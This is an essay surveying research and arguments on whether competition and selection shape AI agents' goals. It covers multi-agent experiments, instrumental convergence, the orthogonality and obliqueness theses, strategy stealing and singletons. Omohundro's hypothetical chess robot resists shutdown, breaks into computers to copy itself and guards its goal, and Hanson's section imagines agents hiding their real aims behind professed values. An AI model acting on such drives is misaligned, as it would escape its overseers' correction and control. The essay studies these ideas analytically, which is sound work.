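Agents can also respond to new conditions without selection or further training. In Pasichnyk (2026), *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gathered food, traded and fought on a grid. They made 11 or 12 trades in a game when each agent needed 2 units of food per turn, 29 when each needed 5, and only 8 when each needed 7. Agents could die but not reproduce, and nothing carried over to the next game, so no strategy could evolve. Pasichnyk attributes all the behaviour to the model's earlier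 training. The study ran only one game for most levels of scarcity, so the rise and fall in trading may be partly chance.

An agent's training method can matter as much as its reward. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on the conflict between task and rule. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. The predicting networks came close to choosing each action as often as the environment rewarded it, provided they could keep training on their whole history. The reinforcement networks received the same information but moved towards always taking whichever action was rewarded more often. That policy is best for a single copy, but in this model it eventually drives a lineage extinct.

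Memory affected how long the networks kept following the rule. After training in which the rule sometimes mattered, Brennan and colleagues put the networks in an environment that rewarded only the task. In situations where the earlier environment had never rewarded breaking the rule, predicting networks that trained only on their latest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 new experiences per situation. Those that kept training on their whole history broke it 12% of the time after 21. Nobody had selected among the networks, so someone who saw only their final behaviour could easily mistake the effects of memory for those of selection.

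### How to test for a changed goal

None of these studies could have detected a change in terminal goals, because the language models never changed and the agents in the more abstract simulations had either no goals or fixed ones. A better experiment is possible but would be demanding.

An experiment on how selection changes AI agents' goals would need agents whose goals can change and pass to their successors. Researchers could start with models trained to pursue different known goals, let each successor inherit its parent's weights, and alter the weights slightly in each generation. They would also need to save copies of the ancestors, so that they could test ancestors and descendants under the same conditions. Biologists often raise organisms from different populations this way to see which differences are inherited and which are responses to the environment. If the descendants still behaved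 differently from their ancestors, the difference would have to lie in their weights. A Gemini model tested before and after a tournament would show no such difference, because its weights don't change during play.

Researchers would need several populations, because clones can replace each other by chance. If half the agents start with each of two goals that don't affect fitness, either goal is equally likely to take over. The same goal would take over in all ten of ten separate populations only about once in 500 experiments, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Researchers would also want comparison populations in which they altered the weights in the same way but picked the parents at random. Otherwise they might credit selection with a change that the alterations tend to produce by themselves.

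It is harder to show that an inherited difference is a difference in goals. Tests in unfamiliar situations help, because they can reveal differences that normal conditions hide. In familiar situations where breaking the rule had never been rewarded, Brennan and colleagues' predicting networks rarely broke it and their reinforcement networks never did. When the researchers raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training, the predicting networks broke the rule 8% or 9% of the time and the reinforcement networks 69% or 83%, depending on memory. But these networks are small formulas for turning two numbers into a probability, and they may only be extending a pattern differently, without wanting anything.

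Researchers could go further by adapting Dickinson's test for rats, changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the agent changes its behavior. For example, an agent might have learned to acquire computing power, which in its environment produces more copies of the agent and more music. If computing power stopped producing music but still produced copies, an agent that wanted nothing but music for its own sake should stop acquiring it, unless it expected the copies to make music later. An agent that wanted copies should continue. An agent acting out of habit might continue too, so researchers would also have to test the reverse case, in which computing power produces music but no copies.

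To rule out a patient agent that wants copies only as a means to make music, the researchers would have to offer it a last chance to make music in exchange for giving up all future copies. The agent would have to believe the offer, because if it suspected a test, it might refuse in order to protect its real opportunities to make music, and its refusal would look like a preference for copies.

Behaviour alone may therefore not reveal the agents' goals, so researchers would want to examine the models' internal computations too. They could check their methods on models that other researchers had trained to have undisclosed goals. If the methods failed to identify those goals, they could not be trusted to identify evolved ones. Even reliable methods might show only that the descendants of music-loving agents no longer gave up anything for music. To find out what the descendants wanted instead,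 researchers would have to think of that goal and test for it.

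## Whether useful means become final ends

An agent that gathers computing power to make music might have descendants that want computing power for its own sake. Some writers think competition will usually have this effect. They focus mostly on means that help with almost any goal, and Steve Omohundro drew up the best-known list of these.

### Drives that serve almost any goal

*The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) also discusses self-improvement and the protection of one's own goals. Omohundro expects these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted".

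His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the drives with a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It can play more games with more machines and energy, so it has a reason to break into other computers and copy itself. Better software would help with every future game. The robot also has a reason to guard its goal, because a version of itself that wanted something else would stop playing. None of this requires the robot to want survival or resources for their own sake. AI researchers now call this tendency of agents with different terminal goals to share instrumental ones "instrumental convergence".

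There are exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro himself describes cases where an agent would have reason to change its own goals. If a goal took up a lot of memory, for instance, the agent might delete parts it never expected to use. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attacks.

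Self-improvement is risky for the agent because a change that subtly altered the chess robot's goal would spoil all its later games. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes that AIs would have a drive to improve themselves. Salib adds that words like "want" can be metaphors here, because an AI that carries out complex plans will act as if it had goals.

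Omohundro gives competition the more limited role of making agents' preferences consistent. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city they like better. After three moves they are back where they started and three dollars poorer. Rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, so agents that have them tend to lose out. But preferences can be consistent whether an agent wants chess, grain or sand, so this pressure doesn't determine an agent's terminal goal.

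### Land's claim about nature

The British philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes runaway technological change, drew a much stronger conclusion from Omohundro's list. He argued on his blog Xenosystems that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature "has never generated a terminal value" except by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth, so in Land's view every terminal goal began as a useful means and grew into an end. Malcolm Pollack quotes both passages in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) and finds the one about nature plausible.

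The claim that useful means become final ends is at least partly right, since the desires for food and sex probably spread because they were useful. But "instrumental" can mean either that a desire helped genes spread or that an agent wants something as a means. People's ancestors didn't eat *in order to* spread their genes. A miser who began saving for retirement and now can't bear to spend did once want money as a means. For the chess robot's means to become final ends, it would have to change as the miser did.

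"Never" is also too strong, since a preference that makes no difference to fitness can spread by chance, as behavioural clones do. Even if every terminal goal began as a useful means, it wouldn't follow that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes. Parental love probably spread because it helped children survive, but a parent who dies to save a child is not pursuing self-preservation, resources or efficiency.

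Pollack objects that Land can't know there are no purposes outside nature. If there are none, Pollack adds, people are free to choose any goals they like, including loving their neighbours. That seems right, because learning where a value came from doesn't oblige anyone to replace it with the end it used to serve.

### The intelligence pill

Land has a better argument, about what a thinking agent would choose. Jessica Taylor discusses it at length in *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024). Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early theory of AI alignment originated.

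The argument starts from a familiar thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, and he refuses because he doesn't want murders to happen. The usual conclusion is that agents have a reason to keep their goals. Land finds this example unhelpful and imagines a different pill that would make the taker vastly more intelligent but might change their values unpredictably. He argues that anyone who refuses it must trust some other guide to doing the right thing more than they trust intelligence, and he thinks that position defeats itself.

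But an agent could take the pill without valuing intelligence for its own sake. Suppose a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, is offered a pill that would make it ten times as effective but has a 20% chance of erasing its goal. It would take the pill, because doing so yields eight times as many paperclips on average. It would keep taking pills for the same reason, and the chance that it still wants paperclips after ten is about 11%. An agent can therefore lose its goal by pursuing it, but the example doesn't show what it will want instead.

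Taylor is inclined to take Land's pill herself. She thinks people's values are too vague to apply to the universe as it really is until people have thought about them, and that this thinking will change those values. But she doesn't believe Land has shown that a stable paperclip maximiser is impossible. She also sees no general conflict between a desire to think and other desires, such as the desire for friendship.

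Land also appeals to competition. If some agents cultivate their intelligence and others refuse to, he asks, who is going to win?

### A selection argument against narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself will remain devoted to some narrow goal it happened to pick up in training. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. This is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents are possible.

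The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent understands its goal through concepts it has learned, and those concepts change as it becomes more intelligent.
2. Keeping a narrow goal fixed through these changes takes effort, much of which an agent that values intelligence itself can avoid.
3. Agents compete for long enough, and closely enough, that this effort affects which of them win.
4. The winners will therefore tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

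People recognise paperclips easily, but a paperclip maximiser that understood the world mainly through fundamental physics would have to keep translating between that physics and the human concept of a paperclip. It would also have to keep caring about paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident of training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more competitive but weaken that desire. The essay calls this burden an "alignment tax".

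The author thinks intelligence escapes most of the tax because it helps an animal adapt to many ways of life, whereas claws and camouflage suit particular ones. But the essay offers no reassurance about human survival, since an AI devoted to becoming more intelligent might be as indifferent to people as one devoted to paperclips.

Two related posts support the idea that goals and intelligence depend on each other. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to compress what it knows, and some concepts will be too large to fit. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that a fully general system that could serve any goal equally well would take too many resources to build. Real systems give up some generality to be better at particular things.

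These points don't clearly favour intelligence as a goal, though. An agent with only one goal can save effort by ignoring whatever is irrelevant to it. The sand-counter doesn't have to know what makes a poppy beautiful. If generality takes a lot of effort, a narrow goal may be an advantage.

### Pursuing intelligence as a means

The standard reply to arguments of this kind is that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means and do just as well as one that pursues it as an end. *Instrumental goals equally tractable* applies this reply to resources. Competent agents constantly work out how to take one step without ruining their chances of taking the next. An agent that gathers resources in order to make paperclips adds one more step to a long chain, which seems unlikely to make it much worse at gathering resources. If so, selecting the agents that gather resources best would not remove those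 that want resources only as a means.

The essay's author accepts that agents can pursue science or computing power without valuing either for its own sake, but replies that what matters is whether an agent's motives hold up as it reflects on them, changes its concepts and meets problems nobody foresaw. This is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the argument depend on how much an agent loses by keeping a narrow goal, which the essay doesn't estimate.

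The way the cost grows may matter more than its initial size. Suppose two agents each have 1,000 units of computing power, and whatever they don't spend grows by 10% per period. One wants only intelligence. The other wants paperclips, and spends 1 unit at the start of each period on keeping its goal intact. After n periods the paperclip maximiser has

989 × 1.1ⁿ + 11

units, while its rival has 1,000 × 1.1ⁿ. It never falls more than 1.1% behind. If it instead has to spend 1% of everything it owns in each period, it falls from half of the combined total to 1% in about 457 periods.

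A single definition of "paperclip" might take the same resources however large the agent becomes, since every copy can use it, but checking that each new copy still wants paperclips would take more as the copies multiplied. Whether the total grows with the agent therefore depends on how the agent works. The agent could also postpone much of the work of translating its goal into specifics. It needs to remember that it wants paperclips, but it doesn't have to settle exactly what counts as one until it starts making them.

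An agent that wants intelligence must still learn physics and fend off rivals, as any agent must. "Intelligence" is hardly a clearer idea than "paperclip", so the agent would have to decide whether a faster computer or a larger memory counted as more intelligence, and keep that standard steady as its concepts changed. It would also have to reject changes that made it more competitive but less intelligent.

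### When more intelligence is a burden

Such changes may be common. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If simple agents could copy themselves using very few resources and steal useful tricks from each other, large numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This may be true of ants, but it doesn't show that a little more intelligence is always worth the resources it requires.

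Suppose an agent uses a share x of its computing power to improve itself and the rest to make copies. Its numbers grow at a rate proportional to √x (1 − x), so each further improvement helps less than the last. Growth is fastest when x is one third. An agent that values self-improvement for its own sake and uses half its computing power on it grows about 8% more slowly. Among these agents, selection would favour those that improved themselves only as far as this sped up their growth.

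Wanting a useful thing for its own sake helps most when an agent plans badly. In a LessWrong discussion, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, Taylor gives the example of training an AI to beat the video game Minecraft. Rewarding the AI only when it wins fails in practice. It is much more likely to win if programmers reward it for exploring and finding resources, even though those rewards no longer match what they want.

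Samuelson and Swinkels's agents likewise benefit from liking food only while they misjudge what eating will do for them. By the same reasoning, a love of intelligence should help a poor planner but hinder a very good one, which would already pursue intelligence as far as was useful. Land and the essay's author expect the love of intelligence to be strongest among the most advanced agents, but if planning keeps improving, selection could weaken it.

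### Wanting other things as well

Even if competition favoured agents that love intelligence, those agents could still love other things. A mathematician may enjoy thinking for its own sake and also love her children, and an AI might value both intelligence and chess. Competition would remove the love of chess only if it were itself a disadvantage, for example because the AI kept stopping to play. An AI as patient as the sand-counter would avoid most of that disadvantage.

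The essay's evidence from human history is open to a similar objection. The essay points out that people have not stayed tied to the narrow desires evolution gave them. An urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the early universe, and a desire for status has led to rockets, category theory and people who ruin their lives over chess. The essay concludes that goals broaden as intelligence grows.

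These examples suggest that goals change, but in many directions. The essay mentions monasteries and concern for animals, neither of which has much to do with becoming more intelligent. Selection produced human values that are not about selection. The author says that people "rebelled against the criteria" by which evolution shaped them. If intelligent creatures can do this, intelligent AIs might also stop wanting whatever competition favoured in their ancestors.

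The argument also depends on competition lasting. In the author's view, the strongest objection is that one agent with a narrow goal might gain permanent control before selection has time to act.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She thinks that agents' goals tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but that different agents need not end up with the same goals. She rejects the view that terminal goals are fully independent of intelligence, which would mean that an agent's intelligence reveals nothing about what it wants. She also rejects Land's "diagonal" view, that terminal goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

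Taylor's first argument builds on the point about circular preferences. An agent with little computing power can't make all its preferences consistent, because there are too many combinations to check. A more intelligent agent can come closer. Some inconsistent sets of goals will therefore be common among simple agents and rare among advanced ones, so intelligence and goals are related. But consistent agents can still want very different things, so she doesn't expect their goals to converge.

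Taylor also argues that an agent's goals depend on its ontology, meaning its picture of what exists. People who learn physics sometimes wonder whether free will is real, and it isn't obvious how their old values apply to a world of particles. Researchers have looked for ways to translate old goals into new concepts, but Taylor finds their solutions unsatisfactory. She would give up this argument if someone found a good solution.

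On Taylor's view, there may be no correct way for a paperclip maximiser to translate its goal. An AI that learns to simulate paperclips in perfect detail has to decide whether the simulated ones count, and its original goal may not settle the matter. Two AIs that began with the same goal could reasonably decide differently. This problem is different from the essay's alignment tax, because the essay assumes that the maximiser could translate its goal with enough effort.

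She also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values carrying an umbrella at 2 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. This person expects to gain ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ by carrying it. A second person thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but values carrying the umbrella in the rain at only 1, and so expects to gain ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. If the second person's other values for rainy days are also half the first's, and their values for dry days are the same, the two will always make the same choice, because the doubled odds of rain cancel out the halved values.

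Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. The example shows that behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and values, but an agent might still store the two separately and revise only its beliefs.

Taylor uses the same idea to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty figuring out how to make lots of paperclips, so an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. Taylor largely accepts this, but she notes that Yudkowsky has replaced a strange desire with a strange belief, and that more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens would pay for.

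Taylor models how goals might change on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market in which computer programs trade on whether each statement is true. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the starting assumptions, and the market can settle on many different probabilities for them, but those probabilities still shift over time as they become more consistent with one another. Taylor suspects that values behave similarly, and that thinking revises them without determining where they end up.

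Her very rough guess is that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which is almost Land's diagonal, though she isn't sure what question she is answering. Her review of Land helps explain the small angle, because in it she expects an AI that shares human values and a paperclip maximiser to agree about most things for perhaps millions of years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy, but they would disagree about what to build afterwards.

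This is instrumental convergence on a very large scale, and it doesn't show that the two AIs have similar terminal goals. Wei Dai argued in a comment on Taylor's post that the remaining differences are what matter. If superintelligent AIs can end up with different values, and people would endorse only some of those values, giving an AI the right ones is still just as important.

### Evidence that would separate these views

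The essay lists several findings that would count against the argument. Increasingly capable models might keep the exact goals of their training through major changes in their concepts. Agents with rigid, narrow goals might regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Self-modifying systems might protect whatever goals they inherited without drifting towards a general desire for more options.

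The author also predicts that successful agents will devote more and more of their behaviour to becoming more intelligent and capable. Seeing this happen wouldn't distinguish the essay's view from Omohundro's, because agents that want intelligence only as a means would do the same. An experiment like the one proposed for music-loving agents could tell the two views apart if each population began with a different narrow goal and the agents could improve themselves.

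| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Terminal goals are independent of intelligence | Descendants keep their ancestors' goals, at little cost |
| Intelligence becomes the terminal goal | Every population comes to choose more intelligence even when it has no further use |
| Obliqueness | Goals change as concepts change, but the populations end up wanting different things |

The clearest test would again be what an agent does when it has little time left. An agent that valued intelligence only as a means to making paperclips should stop improving itself and start making them, while one that valued intelligence for its own sake should keep improving itself.

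Researchers could also measure the alignment tax directly. They could take agents of equal ability, give some of them narrow goals, teach them all new concepts and compare how fast they grew. If the difference was small and stayed the same as the agents became larger, competition would have little effect on which goals survived. If the difference grew in proportion to their size, the essay's argument would be much stronger.

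Comparison populations that improved themselves without competing would show how much of any change in goals came from learning or reflection instead of selection.

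## Whether agents with other goals can keep up with pure replicators

An agent that wants anything besides copies of itself must eventually spend resources on that other goal. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition would eventually eliminate such agents. He imagined human minds running on computers, where they could copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spent part of their time on jokes, friendship, art and games would lose ground to those that only worked and made copies, which would eventually own nearly everything.

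Bostrom thought evolution could eliminate today's pleasures even though it had produced them. Humour and dancing may have spread because they showed other people how clever or healthy someone was. Minds on computers might prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting an employer inspect them, and dancing would then use up resources without any benefit in competition. In his bleakest scenario, the survivors aren't conscious.

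Agents that lose this kind of competition don't necessarily die out. Suppose pure replicators and agents with other goals start in equal numbers, and the replicators double in each period while the others grow by 90%. After 100 periods the others are 0.6% as numerous as the replicators, but they have still multiplied more than 10²⁷ times. The loss becomes serious when space or energy runs out, because the replicators will by then have taken almost all of it.

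### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman answered this worry in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they could put off creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within their range.

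Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe would carry an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' instructions to start creating happy lives later might increase this data by a billionth, and the data would weigh little next to the fuel, engines, shielding and factories. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four light-days.

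The figure of a trillionth is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on its accuracy. With a penalty of one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind at the same point, which is still much less than the width of the Milky Way.

In an endless universe, even the smaller penalty would be ruinous. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind and surrounded by Locusts. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch them, so the race ends after some billions of light-years, before selection has had much time to act.

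The Locusts would also waste a lot, perhaps dismantling a whole solar system to make one rocket slightly faster. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same early on, when a little extra speed wins a lot of territory, but to stop as unclaimed territory runs out. They would have no reason to use up the last systems they reached.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed, provided the Eudaimonians control a large part of the frontier at the start and are patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until their systems are too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that giving a probe self-control is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

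### Strategy stealing

The Eudaimonians are using a general method called strategy stealing. The term comes from mathematics. In some two-player games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with alien goals does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with comparable resources could do something similar and gain about as much. He means "flexible" influence, such as money, computing power or territory, which its owner can later use for any purpose.

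Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does, so people would keep 99% of the influence. This argument, which Christiano took from Jessica Taylor, requires only that no group's goals put it at a disadvantage, however fiercely the groups compete.

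Wei Dai questioned whether influence that people can use later is always enough, since some of what they value may depend on acting early. He also thought people might be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. The patient sand-counter doesn't have this second problem, because it is assumed to reason as well as its rivals.

### Costs that compound

Whether strategy stealing works depends less on the size of the cost than on how often an agent pays it. Let c₁ be the fraction of its growth that a lineage gives up for its other goal in the first generation, c₂ the fraction in the second, and so on. If it starts level with a pure replicator, its size after T generations, as a share of the replicator's, is

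(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) ⋯ (1 − c_T)

When the fitness losses are small, this is close to e raised to the power of minus their sum. A lineage can therefore withstand losses forever if their total stays small, but not a constant loss, however tiny, because the total then grows without limit.

| Growth given up for the other goal | Size compared with the rival after 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
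|---|---|---|
| 1%, once | 99% | 99% |
| 1% at first, halving every generation | 98% | 98% |
| 0.01% in every generation | 99% | 90% |
| 1% in every generation | 37% | 0.004% |

Bostrom's fun-loving minds are in the last row because they take time off in every generation. Shulman's Eudaimonians are trying to get into the first row. Their disadvantage is very small, and their competition eventually ends.

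The length of a generation matters too. AI agents with a new generation every day would reach their thousandth generation in less than three years. If each generation lasted a century, that would take 100,000 years, and something other than selection might well decide the outcome first.

Whether an agent with other goals can keep up with pure replicators depends on whether it can postpone what those goals require. An agent that values music or counting sand can pursue these later. The objections to strategy stealing concern requirements that an agent can't postpone.

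### Checking successors

The online essay *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* focuses on a disadvantage that may recur for as long as agents keep improving. An agent that wants music must make sure that its successors want music too, while an agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip much of this checking and try riskier designs. Partly for this reason, the essay estimates at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

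Shulman pointed out that computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors, so a probe's goals should mutate far less than genes do. This protects goals during copying but not during the design of a new kind of mind, which designers can't simply compare with the old one. If useful new designs eventually run out, the checking ends too, and the total effort spent on it is finite.

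Some agents might do better to skip some of the checking. Suppose that checking takes 1% of a lineage's growth in each generation and prevents all drift. Without checking, 0.5% of each generation comes to want something else but grows just as fast. After 100 generations, a lineage of music lovers that checked would be 37% of its rival's size. A lineage that didn't check would be as large as the rival, and 61% of its members would still love music, so skipping the checks would leave more music lovers. If checking took only 0.1% of growth, the lineage that checked would be 90% of its rival's size, and checking would be the better choice.

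According to the essay, competition should therefore favour some intermediate degree of loyalty to old goals. The best degree should be lower where agents enter new territory or try new kinds of technology, because those who grab things quickly gain the most there.

The essay's evidence is that the most powerful human societies are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. But people resent such control and find ways around it. A developer who checks software before copying it faces no such resistance, unless the software is intelligent enough to resist.

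The argument is also less favourable to pure replicators than it seems, because reckless design can win the competition and still leave a population with many different terminal goals. A founder that doesn't care what its successors want may start the largest lineage, but nothing in that lineage preserves the founder's indifference. Its descendants might come to love music or chess, and they will compete as well as their cousins if they are patient about pursuing these goals.

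### Rules, needs and impatience

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected other possible handicaps in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. An agent with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. It loses something each time a rival profits from doing so, and it can't make up for this by lying later. It may recover some of the loss because others prefer partners they can trust, but that depends on whether they can tell which agents are trustworthy.

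The winning strategy may also be bad in itself. If the fastest probes were minds that suffered throughout the journey, the Eudaimonians would have to create that suffering to keep up. When a reader raised this, Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engines and fuel, with little room for computation, so any suffering on board should be small compared with the happiness that came afterwards. This may be right about probes, but it's harder to be confident that suffering would be comparatively small in an economy where thinking is the main activity.

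Supporting human beings is another special need. Carlsmith is sure that biological people will eventually be unable to compete as workers, but he distinguishes the labour from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a guard so that their child doesn't have to fight. Similarly, AIs might compete on behalf of people who no longer work.

Keeping ten billion people alive takes roughly the same amount of food and energy however rich their AIs become, so in a growing civilisation it soon takes a negligible share of total resources. People's fragility is the greater danger. An enemy that needs no air can threaten to poison the atmosphere, and the people's AIs can't make the same threat in return.

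Impatience is easier to quantify. Suppose an agent expands in all directions at a constant speed, so that after t years its territory is proportional to t³ and its proportional growth rate is 3/t per year. If the agent discounts future enjoyment by 1% a year and has to choose one moment to stop and enjoy everything, it should stop when 3/t falls to 1%, after only 300 years. To keep going for 10 billion years, it would need a discount rate below three ten-billionths a year.

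The agent needn't stop expanding everywhere at once. As Hanson suggested, it can use the systems behind the frontier for its own goals while its probes carry on, so long as those systems are no longer useful to the probes. An agent's patience is also separate from its goals. An agent that wants to count grains of sand can be patient or impatient, and competition over long periods should favour the patient one.

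People may be in a worse position than sand-counters. Christiano suggested that those who care less about the distant future might suffer only a one-time disadvantage in influencing it. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time disadvantage could lose much of the universe's potential value, because people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared more. The first row of the table is reassuring only when the one-time loss is small. An agent that gives up 90% of its resources at the start, perhaps by trusting the wrong AI, grows as fast as its rival from then on but stays a tenth of its size.

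Carlsmith also mentions agents that are less cautious or reflective, and values that are easier to spread by persuasion. He concedes that he is free to choose which rival to use in the comparison. For almost any goal, someone can describe a rival with an advantage over agents who have that goal, but that rival may never exist. Agents with bad goals can also have awkward needs and scruples.

### Rivals who enjoy the waste

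Two civilisations might each burn stars to stay ahead of the other, although both would prefer to slow down. Carlsmith thinks this is the easier problem, since everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. Even a paperclip maximiser would agree to slow down, because it wants the metal for paperclips.

Locusts want to consume resources quickly, so they lose nothing by turning a galaxy into fuel for a 1% gain in speed, and they would gain nothing from an agreement to stop. Agents who love building weapons would likewise have no reason to agree to end an arms race. Carlsmith thinks strategy stealing is most likely to fail in such cases, because the Eudaimonians can match the Locusts only by destroying the things they were competing for.

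How much they have to destroy depends on how many resources defence takes compared with attack. Suppose both sides hold equal resources and the Locusts spend everything on weapons. If a defender can hold its territory with a hundredth of what the attacker spends, the Eudaimonians need 1% of their resources for defence and can enjoy the rest. If defence takes as much as attack, they have nothing left to enjoy.

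One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence in space is easier than attack, and therefore that taking no precautions against Locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. The reader argued that everything in space is far apart and hard to reach, which helps whoever arrives first. The reader also mentioned a serious counterargument, that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack. Carlsmith was amused by how often people tell him that defence has the advantage in space. Nobody has any experience of space warfare, so the 80% is best read as an informed hunch.

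Defence also doesn't help against an agent that can destroy everything with few resources. Physicists have discussed vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. If anyone could trigger it deliberately, keeping pace with rivals would not protect against it.

### Whether permanent control would end selection

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world. It could be a government, an AI or a set of rules everyone must follow. A singleton could ban pure replicators, or tax them and subsidise agents with other interests.

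A binding agreement can let agents with other goals keep up with pure replicators without banning anyone. Under the replicator equation, only differences in fitness change a type's share. If every agent has to set aside 1% of its resources for something other than expansion, no agent loses share by doing so. However, the rule must cover all serious competitors, and somebody has to enforce it at the frontier.

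If there is only one agent, a singleton, selection has no population to act on. But a large singleton has parts, and the parts may compete. Beren Millidge calls this danger "mind cancer" in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk from December 2025. A cell in a body can stop cooperating with the others and begin to reproduce for its own benefit, and a copy of a large mind might do the same.

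Distance makes this harder to prevent. Light takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star and more than four years to reach the nearest other star system, Alpha Centauri. A mind spread over both could have only one joint thought every few years, so it would have to send colonists that could decide for themselves, and they might come to disagree with it. Millidge suggests that a mind unable to keep its colonists loyal would prefer not to send them, so their reliability would limit how far it could spread.

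Small risks compound for rulers too. If the chance of a successful breakaway is 0.1% per century, a singleton has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries. To have an even chance of lasting 10 billion years, it would have to keep the risk below about one in 144 million per century. Error correction and identical copies might make that possible, but human institutions give us no reason to expect it.

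Hanson objects for a different reason. He thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for institutions that decay or destroy themselves, and a world government would have no competitors to replace it. It might also forbid distant colonies because it couldn't control them. If other civilisations exist, such a government would eventually meet some that had not held back. Carlsmith doubts that any other civilisations are within reach, but he shares the worry about control. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least where Locusts are concerned, and calls the measures this might take "scary".

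A singleton that lasted would make its goal permanent, whether that goal was counting sand, promoting human happiness or anything else. Selection would explain at most how the singleton came to power. As Millidge notes, it would also have less reason to be consistent, because no rival would be left to exploit any circular preferences.

### Hanson's expectation

Hanson thinks selection is more likely to continue, and he began to describe where it leads in a mailing-list post, *Re: Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997). He argued that the aim of dominating a population in the long term had so far been too abstract for genes to encode, so living things had more direct desires that served it.

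Minds that can think abstractly don't have this limitation. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicted that if evolution continues long enough, people's descendants will probably understand in abstract terms that they want more descendants. He argued that this single aim would guide them better in a varied and changing world than a collection of appetites would.

This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's result that extra desires become a disadvantage as agents understand the world better. But Hanson's argument applies equally to agents that want descendants only as a means to another goal, such as the patient sand-counter.

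Hanson's later post, *More On Evolved Values*, changes the prediction and makes it harder to test. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who manages how the rest of the mind appears to others. An agent may do best if some hidden part of it wants long-term evolutionary success while its conscious mind sincerely professes nicer values, so asking such agents what they want would not show whether the prediction is right.

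Hanson finds changing values tolerable. He imagines descendants who communicate by text and so lose interest in sound, until music becomes a minority taste. He doesn't think this would be terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify gambling on an all-powerful AI to prevent it. Competition has produced at least half a billion years of animals with brains and about a hundred billion human lives, and he judges that on average these lives have been worth living.

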